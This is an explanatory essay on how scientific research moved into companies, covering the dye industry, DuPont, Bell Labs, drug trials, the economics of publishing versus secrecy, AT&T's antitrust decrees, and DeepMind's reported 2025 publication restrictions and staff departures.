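# What happened to scientific fields when their core research moved inside companies

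## How research moved into companies, and what could change when it did

Industrial research is scientific work that companies pay for and carry out in their own laboratories. At the start of the twentieth century, American firms did no scientific research of their own. They later set up laboratories that produced nylon and the transistor, and a few of these led their fields for long periods. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) puts American business spending on basic and applied research at nearly $90 billion in 2020, almost half of the national total.

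When a field's core research moves inside companies, people outside may lose access to results, the means to repeat them, and the training needed to judge them. How much they lose depends partly on how the research moved, and this happened in quite different ways in the fields that serve as precedents for AI.

### Four fields and their routes

The synthetic dye industry began in London. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student, accidentally made a purple dye while trying to synthesise quinine, and a year later he opened a factory with his father and brother. British and French firms led for about a decade. German firms started by copying them, but held about half of the world market by 1870 and about 85% by 1914. In *The Coevolution of Industries and National Institutions*, Murmann (2002) argues that German dye firms and German university chemistry strengthened each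 other. Chemists moved between them, the two sides did business together and lobbied for each other, and the state supported them. Murmann points out that cheap materials and local demand do not explain Germany's lead, because German dye makers imported much of their coal tar from Britain, and Britain's capacity in cotton spindles was 23 times Germany's in 1852.

According to a 1992 history, *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900*, the larger German dye firms set up their own research organisations between 1877 and 1883, when Germany already dominated the trade. University-trained chemists had worked in industry since the start of the century, but as managers, works chemists and analysts, and only rarely as researchers. German chemistry grew in both universities and companies, so it is a poor example of science leaving the universities.

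American corporate research arose in the 1920s because the universities were behind. General Electric had run out of trial-and-error ways to stop its light bulbs blackening. Irving Langmuir, an American chemist with a doctorate from Göttingen, traced the problem to tungsten evaporating from the filament, and filled the bulb with inert gas instead of trying to improve the vacuum. The chemical company DuPont studied polymers, the long-chain molecules in its paints, rubber and rayon, and this work led to nylon. DuPont's research budget in 1930 was $5.5 million, more than the combined research spending of the universities of Chicago and California, the two largest academic spenders. DuPont had more than 3,000 laboratory staff, but Arora and colleagues count only 21 scientific papers from the company between 1926 and 1940, a figure that may reflect the habits of the field as well as company policy.

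To test the explanation more widely, the researchers collected records on 466 American firms that patented in those years. For each firm, they identified the scientific fields its patents drew on and calculated Europe's share of all European and American papers in those fields. A high share meant that American science lagged where the firm needed it. Firms facing a gap one standard deviation wider published about twice as many papers. This pattern came almost entirely from firms whose patents cited scientific articles. The firms that invested in science also tended to be large and to face little competition.

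These are correlations, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, and no outside event separates cause from effect. Europe was well ahead in chemistry and physics, the sciences most useful to chemical and electrical firms, so part of the pattern might have appeared even if American universities had been stronger. The history of electronics makes the explanation more plausible. Between 1920 and 1925 American universities supplied fewer than a tenth of the papers in the *Transactions of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers*, and until the 1930s no leading American university produced more than two doctorates a year in the subject. Murmann (2012) argues that over long periods a nation cannot stay strong in an industry and weak in the matching science. American electronics did so for a while by relying on European discoveries, and then the universities caught up. In the early 1950s MIT alone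 produced thirteen doctorates a year in the subject.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, came out of the same shortage. In 1913 AT&T bought the rights to the Audion, an erratic early vacuum tube that even its inventor, Lee De Forest, understood poorly. The scientist H.D. Arnold and a team of twenty-five spent two years making it reliable, and by 1915 it was amplifying calls between New York and San Francisco. In the late 1940s William Shockley's group at Bell Labs built the transistor. The chip industry began when people took knowledge from Bell Labs to new companies. Shockley left to start a company in California, several of his staff left it to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of Fairchild's founders later started Intel.

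Bell Labs' later history is largely one of research leaving companies. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi document in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* that large American firms withdrew from science between 1980 and 2006. In *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues propose that this happened partly because universities and startups began to commercialise academic discoveries themselves, so fewer firms needed a laboratory to absorb outside science.

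In pharmaceuticals, testing moved into companies. Drug companies had laboratories early on. Parke-Davis, a Detroit firm, recruited two scientists from the nearby University of Michigan to help mass-produce the diphtheria antitoxin, which German and French researchers had discovered in 1894. But for much of the later twentieth century, companies relied on physicians at academic medical centres to run their clinical trials, and those physicians often helped design and analyse them. During the 1990s, companies shifted much of this work to contract research organisations, commercial firms that run trials for a fee. Universities kept a large part in discovery. Arora and Belenzon (2023) recount in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that University of Pennsylvania researchers did some of the foundational science for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, startups developed key parts of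 the delivery technology, and established firms, notably Pfizer, handled testing and production.

AI research moved into companies more recently, when universities were strong in the field. University groups had done much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's systems. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won a prominent image-recognition contest with a neural network, and Google bought their small company the next year. A few companies now produce almost all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, largely because training them costs so much. The nearest precedent for that cost is electronics between the wars. In 1930 AT&T's research budget was about nine times the University of Chicago's. But American universities had never led in electronics, so they had much less to lose than they did in AI.

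### The norm of open science

People who complain about company secrecy assume that scientists ought to share their findings. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of that duty in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which described four norms that scientists feel bound by, even if they don't always live up to them. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in Merton's non-political sense, means that findings are common property. Disinterestedness means keeping private interest out of results, and organised scepticism means testing every claim. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of common ownership. Under that norm, discoverers own only the recognition for their findings, and they have to publish to get it.

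Ambitious people need an incentive, not just a moral rule, to give their work away. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrasted a scientific community that adds to a public stock of knowledge with a technological community that seeks private returns from discoveries, and asked how rewarding priority, the credit for being first, fits with disclosure. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, explains that an employer can see whether a researcher turns up at the laboratory, but hours are a bad measure of discovery. Universities therefore pay a basic salary, often for teaching, and then reward results with promotion, prizes and esteem. To earn these rewards, a researcher has to be first and convince other experts, and both require publication. Openness also lets others discard wrong results quickly and avoid duplicating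 work. A company, by contrast, earns money from a finding by controlling who else can use it.

David also sees faults in universities. Academics racing for priority withhold data from each other, and they get little credit for repeating a published study. Replication was therefore scarce in open science too, so companies are not responsible for every unrepeated result in the fields they lead. David thinks a society needs both public and proprietary research, and that policy should keep private claims from encroaching too far on public research.

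### Why firms underinvest in basic research

In two early papers on the economics of research, Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why a market left to itself will produce too little science. Arrow gave three causes in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. First, research is risky, and a firm cannot fully insure against failure because the insurance would weaken its reasons to succeed. Second, the firm captures only part of the value of what it finds. Third, information costs almost nothing to pass on, so any price keeps away some people who could have used it. Information is also awkward to sell, because a buyer cannot tell its value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward.

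The problem is worst for basic research, whose results serve mainly as the starting point for other research. Arrow imagined a firm that discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the firm charge people who use the metal for its heat resistance, but the firm could hardly charge an inventor who hears of the discovery and starts testing related metals. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies not run for profit, would have to pay for much of this research.

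On this theory the corporate laboratories of the 1920s look odd, especially because dominant firms owned them. Arrow argued that monopoly weakens the incentive to invent. Suppose an invention modestly cuts the cost of a unit from *c* to *c′*. In a competitive industry the inventor can charge a royalty of *c* − *c′* on every unit sold. A monopolist sells fewer units and already earns a profit on them, and Arrow showed that its gain is always less than *c* − *c′* times that smaller output. He allowed that monopoly might still do better for one reason, that a monopolist may keep more of the benefit. The interwar evidence fits this exception. Firms such as AT&T and General Electric had few rivals to pick up spillovers, the benefits that others gain from a firm's research without paying for it. So a firm's willingness to do basic science can depend on its market power, and may fade if the firm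 loses that power.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his 1959 argument, including the view that patents on basic findings hold back both science and technology, but he had come to doubt other parts. Studying the transistor persuaded him that a good deal of basic research starts from practical puzzles. Shockley, for example, revised the theory of semiconductors because a device his team had built worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Nelson also came to think it misleading to treat universities as a remedy for market failure, since they have their own traditions and ways of advancing science, so money alone will not replace a university's part in a field. In the 1959 paper he had preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they were more used to making findings fully public.

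### Scrutiny, replication and training

Independent scrutiny is the examination of a claim or product by people who do not depend on its owner for pay, access or the right to publish. Replication means repeating a study, with new data or the original materials, to see whether the result holds. Academic training is how universities teach students to do research and judge other people's, largely by having them work on real problems alongside their teachers.

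A university department supplies some teaching, research, publication, scrutiny and replication, but these don't have to occur together. Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident", and there is no reason to expect the same fit in a company. A regulator can scrutinize a drug company's trial records without anyone running the trial again. A company can soundly replicate its own experiment in a second laboratory without any independent person looking at the work. Publication doesn't guarantee that outsiders can repeat the work, either. Between the wars, according to Arora and colleagues, only DuPont and the University of Wisconsin operated an ultracentrifuge, a machine for separating substances by molecular weight, so hardly anyone else could have checked a result that depended on one.

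Even when results are public, universities may train too few people who can challenge them. In the early 1920s anyone could read the electronics journals, but American universities were producing very few people with the background to dispute what company scientists wrote there. A field can also have plenty of capable graduates without access to what they want to examine. Requiring a company to release data would help those graduates, but would have done little for electrical engineering in 1922.

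This comparison is limited because it covers only a few well-documented fields, and their being well documented probably means that something went unusually right or wrong in each. Fewer historians have studied fields where research moved into companies and few people minded. There is also no control group, since nobody can observe the German dye industry without its universities, or drug testing in the 1990s with the academic centres still in charge. War, regulation and antitrust policy were also changing these industries at the same time. The histories can establish that a particular loss has happened and how it came about, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is in AI.

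## Why companies publish, patent or keep research secret

Scientists at the drug company Merck published more than 10,000 papers between 1985 and 1997, even though a company that earns money by controlling a finding seems to have little reason to publish it. Scientists at the chip maker Intel published 665 over the same years. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) give both counts in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* and try to explain why some companies allow publication and others don't.

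Scientists who want recognition may accept lower pay from a company that lets them publish. Doing research also builds a company's absorptive capacity, its ability to understand and use outside research, and economists have called publishing a "ticket of admission" to the academic circles where new results appear first. Companies can also use papers to persuade investors, regulators and customers that a product rests on good science. The main drawback is that rivals read the papers too. Economists have measured the effects on pay and on rivals fairly well, but the other benefits much less well.

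### What scientists will give up to publish

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether researchers accept lower pay for jobs where they can pursue and publish their own research. The study compared the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received. Comparing average salaries across companies would be misleading, because companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who earn more anywhere. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even among jobs outside universities. A working-paper version put the discount at about 25%. The result depends heavily on comparing offers made to the same person, which suggests that the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money.

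The wage discount is the net result of two opposing effects. A taste for science pushes wages down. But if publishing also makes the company more productive, because its scientists hear of useful discoveries sooner, the scientists may receive some of that gain as higher wages. The negative result therefore means only that the taste effect was larger, not that absorptive capacity is worthless. Stern's measure also combines the freedom to publish with the freedom to choose what to work on, and an employer can withdraw one without the other.

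Scientists differ widely in how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay. *The Price of Silence*, which reports the pair's earlier survey of 1,400 young life scientists, explains how they measured this extra pay. They asked each person for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between the two salaries is what a company would have to pay that person to give up publishing. Respondents might choose differently if they had a real job offer.

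These findings suggest that a company can keep its research secret cheaply by hiring scientists who don't care about publishing. But candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those from top universities, wanted more money to give up publishing, and they were expensive to hire even where they could publish. A secretive company may therefore save on wages but end up with weaker scientists.

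This can be reconciled with Stern's result because Stern compared different offers to the same person, while Sauermann and Roach compared different people. A brilliant biologist may take a pay cut to publish and still earn more than a mediocre one who can't. Stern's biologists also had several offers each, so they may have been unusually good and unusually keen on publishing.

Sauermann and Roach add that scientists who publish to advance science may accept lower pay for a whole career. Those who publish to attract their next employer will later ask for a raise or leave, so the company saves on their wages only temporarily.

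### What rivals take

Research findings can spill over to other institutions quickly. After two IBM researchers in Zurich announced high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, groups elsewhere, including at Bell Labs, made important further discoveries within weeks. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) quote a former Bell Labs researcher's account of this case, then try to measure how much such spillovers cost.

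The researchers used patents' citations of scientific papers to trace who used corporate research. They collected about 800,000 papers published between 1980 and 2015 that listed American manufacturing firms, and checked whether the patents citing them belonged to the same firm or to another one. They gave more weight to a citation from another firm if the two firms sold similar products. To check whether citations reflect real use, they compared them with a 1994 survey of laboratory directors. Directors at firms whose patents cited more corporate papers also rated other companies' research as more important to their own projects.

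A firm's market value, relative to its assets, was higher when its own patents cited its papers and lower when rivals' patents did. For an average firm, one more citation from its own patents was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year, and one more from a close rival's patents with somewhat fewer. The lower market value associated with rivals' citations is also evidence against the idea that companies publish mainly for reputation. If papers served mostly to impress customers and regulators, citations from rivals should raise the firm's value because they would confirm the quality of its science.

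A promising new field could distort these comparisons, because a firm would publish more in it and rivals would cite more of what it published. Arora and colleagues addressed this by using differences in research tax credits, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the firm's own science. This correction increased the estimated harm from rivals. They still do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and the estimates for a firm's use of its own papers could still have the same problem.

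Companies now have less reason to publish their research. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a summary of the study by Arora and colleagues, corporate patents in 1990 were about as likely to cite the firm's own science as a rival's. By 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's. In a rough calculation, Arora and colleagues find that this growth in spillovers to rivals could account for up to 40% of the long-run fall in corporate papers. They don't know why spillovers grew, but possible causes include faster communication and court decisions that weakened patents.

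The study measures research by published papers, so it can't distinguish a company that stopped doing science from one that continued but stopped publishing. The difference matters to outsiders because a company that continued its research may have important results that only its staff know.

### The bargain between scientist and company

Suppose a company employs 200 scientists who would each work for $150,000 a year if they could publish, but would want $200,000 if they could not. Letting them publish saves the company $50,000 per scientist, or $10 million a year. If rivals would use the papers to reduce its profits by $4 million a year, the company publishes and is $6 million a year better off. If they would reduce its profits by $40 million a year, it pays the higher salaries and keeps the research secret.

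If the company can find 200 equally good scientists who don't care about publishing and will work for $150,000 each, the saving disappears, and a loss of $4 million from publishing is enough to make secrecy the better choice. As Arrow's argument implies, none of these sums includes what the papers are worth to a university group that wants to build on the results or check them.

The model of Gans, Murray and Stern adds patents to this choice. One scientist and one firm negotiate before a project begins. They agree on a wage *w*, on whether to patent the result (*i* = 1 if so, 0 if not), and on how much to publish, *d*, which runs from nothing to everything. The scientist's benefit is *w* + *bd*, where *b* is the value of the recognition that each unit of publication brings. The firm earns a profit of Π if it has the market to itself and a much smaller π if an imitator enters. The probability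 of entry, *F*(*i*, *d*), goes up as the firm publishes more. If the research costs *k*, the firm expects to earn:

Π − *k* − *w* − *F*(*i*, *d*)(Π − π)

The wage only moves money from one side to the other. The two therefore choose the patent and the amount of publication that make their combined benefit as large as possible, and use the wage to share it. The combined benefit is:

*bd* + Π − *k* − *F*(*i*, *d*)(Π − π)

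They have equal bargaining power, so if the risk of entry stays the same, each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the wage by 50 cents. This is how the model produces Stern's wage discount. Publishing an amount *d* is worthwhile when the recognition exceeds the expected loss from the extra imitation:

*bd* > [*F*(*i*, *d*) − *F*(*i*, 0)](Π − π)

A patent can block imitators, but it also helps them because the firm has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The negotiation can therefore end in four ways.

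| Outcome | When the two sides choose it |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | A patent would help imitators more than it blocked them, and recognition is worth less than the harm from a paper |
| Patent only | A patent keeps imitators out, but recognition is still worth less than the harm a paper would add |
| Paper only | Recognition outweighs the harm from a paper, and a patent would help imitators on balance |
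| Patent with paper | A patent keeps imitators out, and recognition outweighs the harm that remains |

Coca-Cola keeps its recipe secret, and long before that the Chamberlen family of English midwives hid the design of the obstetric forceps for three generations. Bell Labs patented the transistor, while Shockley published the theory behind it. Companies still often patent and publish the same work. In a biotechnology sample, 54% of industry-authored papers had a matching patent, as did 30% in a nanotechnology sample. Doing both takes planning, because in the United States a company can't patent an invention if it published it more than a year before applying.

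In this model, stronger patents can make science more open, despite the common worry that they make it more closed, because they reduce the harm a paper does to the company that publishes it. In the toy example, a company facing a $40 million loss from publishing kept its research secret. If a patent stopped four-fifths of the imitation, the loss would fall to $8 million, which is less than the $10 million saving on wages, and the company would publish. A paper also does less harm when it overlaps with the patent, because rivals can already learn from the patent how the invention works.

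The argument holds only if publishing adds less risk with a patent than without one. It could fail if a patent described a tool and a paper described a product made with it, and a rival could learn more from the two together than from either alone. Gans and colleagues consider this unlikely. They are less sure what would happen if the law required more detail in patents. Companies that still patented would lose less by publishing, but others would choose secrecy over patents.

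Merck and Intel fit the prediction, since patents protect drugs unusually well. The spillover study's finding that corporate publishing fell least in the life sciences fits too. But drug companies have to convince doctors and regulators with evidence, so they would probably publish a lot even if their patents were weaker.

The one case of change over time that Gans and colleagues describe is harder to interpret. Human Genome Sciences, a company that searched for useful genes, published 52 papers in 1999. A joint statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair in 2000 then cast doubt on gene patents, and stricter patent rules followed in 2001. From 2001 to 2004 the company published fewer than 40 papers a year. Gans and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker patents led to less openness. Yet over the same period the company increased its patent applications to more than 100 a year,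 which would be surprising if it had lost confidence in patents. The evidence also comes from one company with no comparison, and its plans may have changed for other reasons. In the abstract of their 2013 paper, Gans and colleagues call stronger patents "likely" to drive openness. In the published version, *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2017), they claim only that stronger patents might do so.

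More papers don't always mean more usable science. In an extension of the model, scientists also care about how often later researchers cite them, and a patent owner can charge those researchers for a licence. If a licence saves the next team research costs of *K*, the old firm, the new firm and the new scientist share the saving equally, so the fee is *K*/3. The fee makes patenting more profitable, but it may lead the next team to avoid the subject. Gans and colleagues point to evidence that papers get fewer citations once a patent covers the same work, and that researchers steered away from genes to which the company Celera held rights. Nelson's worry about patents on basic findings can therefore be right even where patents lead companies to publish more.

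### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to a count published by the technology news site Sifted. Google itself published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. OpenAI used that design to build ChatGPT and took an early lead over Google.

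In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The laboratory held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer work today. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the opening of the Financial Times article.

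The bargaining model explains much of this. After ChatGPT, far more money depended on staying ahead, so the gap between Π and π widened. Patents probably help less in AI than in drugs, because a rival can use a published training method inside its own data centre, where the patent owner is unlikely to notice, whereas a copied drug has to be sold openly. The model predicts less publishing when the stakes are high and patent protection is weak.

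The six-month delay is a compromise that the model leaves out, because it accounts for how much is published but not when. In a field moving this fast, waiting half a year may remove most of a paper's value to rivals while still letting the scientist list it on a CV. However, the scientist risks someone else publishing first and getting the credit.

Competition over methods doesn't explain all of the reported restrictions. Three former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind was also reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Such a paper may reduce sales even if rivals can't learn how to build anything from it. Patents would not help, and the result may be just as embarrassing after six months. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's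 models. Publishing that work could have helped DeepMind compete, so perhaps it feared retaliation. Unflattering results matter more for independent scrutiny than training methods do, and companies have the least reason to release them.

Some critics expect the damage to spread to other sciences. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI company, doubted that DeepMind would now be as willing to release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. That is possible, but the reported delay applied to generative AI, and a paper on proteins would be much less useful to a company building a rival to Gemini.

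### Did the rules drive researchers away?

If scientists value publishing, tighter rules should make DeepMind less attractive to them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of these staff for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

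The ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of discontent, because it also depends on growth. A laboratory that loses 5% of its staff each year and grows by 55% hires 12 people for each one who leaves. If growth slows to 5%, the ratio falls to two, though staff are no more likely to leave than before. Growth also helps explain Anthropic's ratio of 22 to 1 in 2025, since its research staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% for DeepMind. The early ratio may also be too high, because Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023, and Zeki may have counted the transfers as new hires.

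Nolan also reports a net loss of specialists in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, but the hiring figures imply that DeepMind gained them. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, and DeepMind was hiring about twice as many people as it lost. It therefore hired about 31 specialists for every 19 who left, although their share of its staff may have fallen.

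Even if departures did rise, there are plenty of other explanations. Five current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had yet to go public. Fortune (2026) reports that Google promised its Gemini 3.5 Pro model for June that summer, then missed that target and another in mid-July. DeepMind had also moved staff from open-ended research to Gemini. A scientist who resented the loss of freedom might have left even if every paper had come out on time. Stern's study can't separate the desire for research freedom from the desire to publish either.

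The destinations of departing DeepMind researchers don't show whether they left because of the publication delay. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who left mainly to publish would presumably choose employers with looser rules, but Zeki's figures don't compare these companies' rules. A better test would compare how often two groups of similar DeepMind researchers left before and after the delay began, one whose papers fell under it and one whose papers did not.

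The hiring surveys suggest that any such effect might be temporary. DeepMind spent years recruiting people who wanted to publish, then changed the terms. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and then had to build products. New recruits know the terms when they sign, and many may not mind them. But if Sauermann and Roach are right about ability, some of the most able researchers will.

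### What other AI companies release

Besides publishing papers, some AI companies release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that among downloads of these models, the share going to those with disclosed training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A few very popular models could account for much of this drop, because the study counts downloads rather than models. Still, the drop is consistent with companies disclosing enough to attract users while withholding what would most help competitors.

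Under this model, AI companies should also be fairly willing to publish safety research, because much of it gives rivals little commercial help, attracts researchers who care about the subject, and may reassure customers and governments. OpenAI's output is consistent with this. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked nine keywords in 180 of the company's publications and 424 of its web articles from 2015 to 2025. "Safety" and "risk" dominated both sets, and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, became a technical focus of the publications more recently. Keyword counts are weak evidence, though, since a paper can mention safety often without testing anything. They also don't show how many safety studies OpenAI finished and held back, or whether those studies made its models look bad.

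## Bell Labs and the decline of corporate publishing

The main evidence that large American companies withdrew from science is that they published less of it, so some of them may have kept doing research and only become more secretive about it. People who regret this withdrawal usually point to Bell Labs, but it operated under conditions few other companies have shared.

### Why Bell Labs could afford to be open

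In the mid-1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of local ones. The local telephone companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which based it on research from Bell Labs. Regulators set telephone charges so that the company could cover its costs and earn a limited return on its investment. Bell could therefore recover its research spending from callers, most of whom had no other telephone company to choose. It would have gained little by cutting research, because regulators could have lowered its charges in response.

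Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues calculate in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that AT&T's research and development spending stayed at about 0.5% of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960. They used the company's annual reports, which may omit some of the spending. Revenue grew from $3.2 billion in 1950 to $11 billion in 1965, and Bell Labs' staff grew from 6,000 to 15,000.

A company this large could also hope to use almost any discovery somewhere. Harold Arnold, the first head of research at Bell Labs, listed magnetism, metallurgy, psychology and meteorology among the fields it should cover. Much of the resulting work had no immediate use. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them.

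Antitrust law gave Bell a reason to share its technology. In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The government accused Bell of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. The case was still open in 1952, when AT&T began licensing its transistor patents and holding symposia to teach other companies about the technology.

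Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger find in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that the transistor spread much faster after 1952, and that both the licences and the teaching at the symposia seem to have contributed. A later cut in royalties did not speed up the transistor's spread any further. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, credited the antitrust suit with allowing the independent American chip industry "to really get started".

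In 1934 Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected people to make fewer calls if someone might record their conversations. AT&T's monopoly paid for the research, but it also gave the company a reason to hide results that threatened its main business.

### The 1956 decree as a natural experiment

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, had lobbied against a break-up, and AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, a total of 7,820, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. Bell had previously charged 1% to 6% of the net sales price of products that used its patents.

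If a government frees the patents it expects to be most useful, compulsory licensing will look more effective than it is. The Bell case largely avoids this problem, since about 58% of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications, and the decree covered them only because Bell owned them. The decree also left the structure of the telephone industry unchanged, so a change in structure can't explain the results.

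Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on innovation by counting citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. For each Bell patent issued before the lawsuit began in 1949, they looked for patents from other owners with the same issue year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They found matches for 4,533 of the 4,731 Bell patents, with 70,180 comparison patents in all. They compared how often other companies cited each group before and after the licences became available.

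| | Citations per patent per year, 1949–54 | Citations per patent per year, 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Both the Bell patents and the matched patents received fewer citations as they aged, but the drop was smaller for the Bell patents. If the Bell patents' citations had fallen by 0.064, as the matched patents' did, the Bell patents would have received 0.115 a year. They received 0.135, about 17% more. For the Bell patents issued before 1949, this comes to 568 extra citations over six years.

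The increase began in 1955, a year before the decree, but the decree could still explain it because some people already knew what was coming. Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in the middle of 1954, and the *New York Times* reported on the settlement talks in May 1955. In early 1955, Bell's pending patents began to take longer than other companies' to be issued, apparently because Bell wanted them to miss the cut-off for free licensing.

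Watzinger and colleagues checked whether citations to Bell's patents rose because Bell's fields had become more popular. They looked at four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, that could already use the patents under earlier agreements. Growing interest in these fields should have led these companies to cite Bell more often too, but their citations did not rise. The four companies made 12% of all citations to Bell patents, so a rise of the same size would probably have been visible.

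Most of the gain came from inventors and companies that had started patenting within the previous ten years and had fewer than ten patents. They cited Bell's patents 32% more often than they otherwise would have, compared with an increase of about 6% for everyone else. Large companies had been able to trade Bell their own patents for a licence, but startups had little to offer.

Anyone could already read these patents before 1956. The decree changed who could use the inventions and at what price, so the 17% measures the value of permission and is weak evidence about the value of disclosure. A citation also shows only that someone built on an invention, not that anyone independently checked Bell's claims about it.

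### Why the gain stopped at telephones

The published version of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. In the working paper, almost all the extra citations also came from patents that had little to do with telephone equipment.

The decree gave rivals Bell's technology but no customers. Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing" to have the right to make a product without a market for it. In fields such as measuring instruments and audio equipment, Bell supplied technology but did not control the buyers, so new companies could sell what they invented.

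Watzinger and colleagues doubt that telecommunications simply ran short of promising ideas after 1956, because citations to Bell's telephone patents followed much the same trend as citations to its other patents, and Bell itself filed no fewer telephone patents than before. Their explanation still depends on assuming that free licences would have helped all these industries about equally if their markets had been open. The break-up of AT&T later opened the telephone market, which allowed a more direct test.

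### What the 1984 break-up removed

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. Under a settlement announced in 1982, AT&T's local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. Bell Labs lost the income from local calls, and Western Electric lost its guaranteed customers. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The *New York Times* warned that Bell Labs might lose money and turn from long-term research to short-term product development.

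*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors patented about 19% more in Bell's fields than would be expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase. This supports the view that a closed market, rather than a shortage of ideas, had held back telephone innovation after 1956.

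To estimate the effect on Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric whose patenting had closely followed Bell's until 1981. Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison predicted, a drop of 24% from Bell's earlier average. But the number of highly cited patents they filed was about 16 a year higher than a second synthetic comparison predicted. AT&T's research and development budget rose from about $2 billion at the break-up to about $2.7 billion in 1988, and roughly a tenth of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research.

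These results are less certain for Bell than for the industry, because Bell is only one company. IBM makes up almost half of the first comparison, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. If this encouraged IBM to patent more, the estimate exaggerates Bell's loss. The study also ends in 1990, and a laboratory can rely for years on people and projects it already has. Scientists later won four Nobel Prizes for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, but the prizes are weak evidence of what research the lab would start in the following decade.

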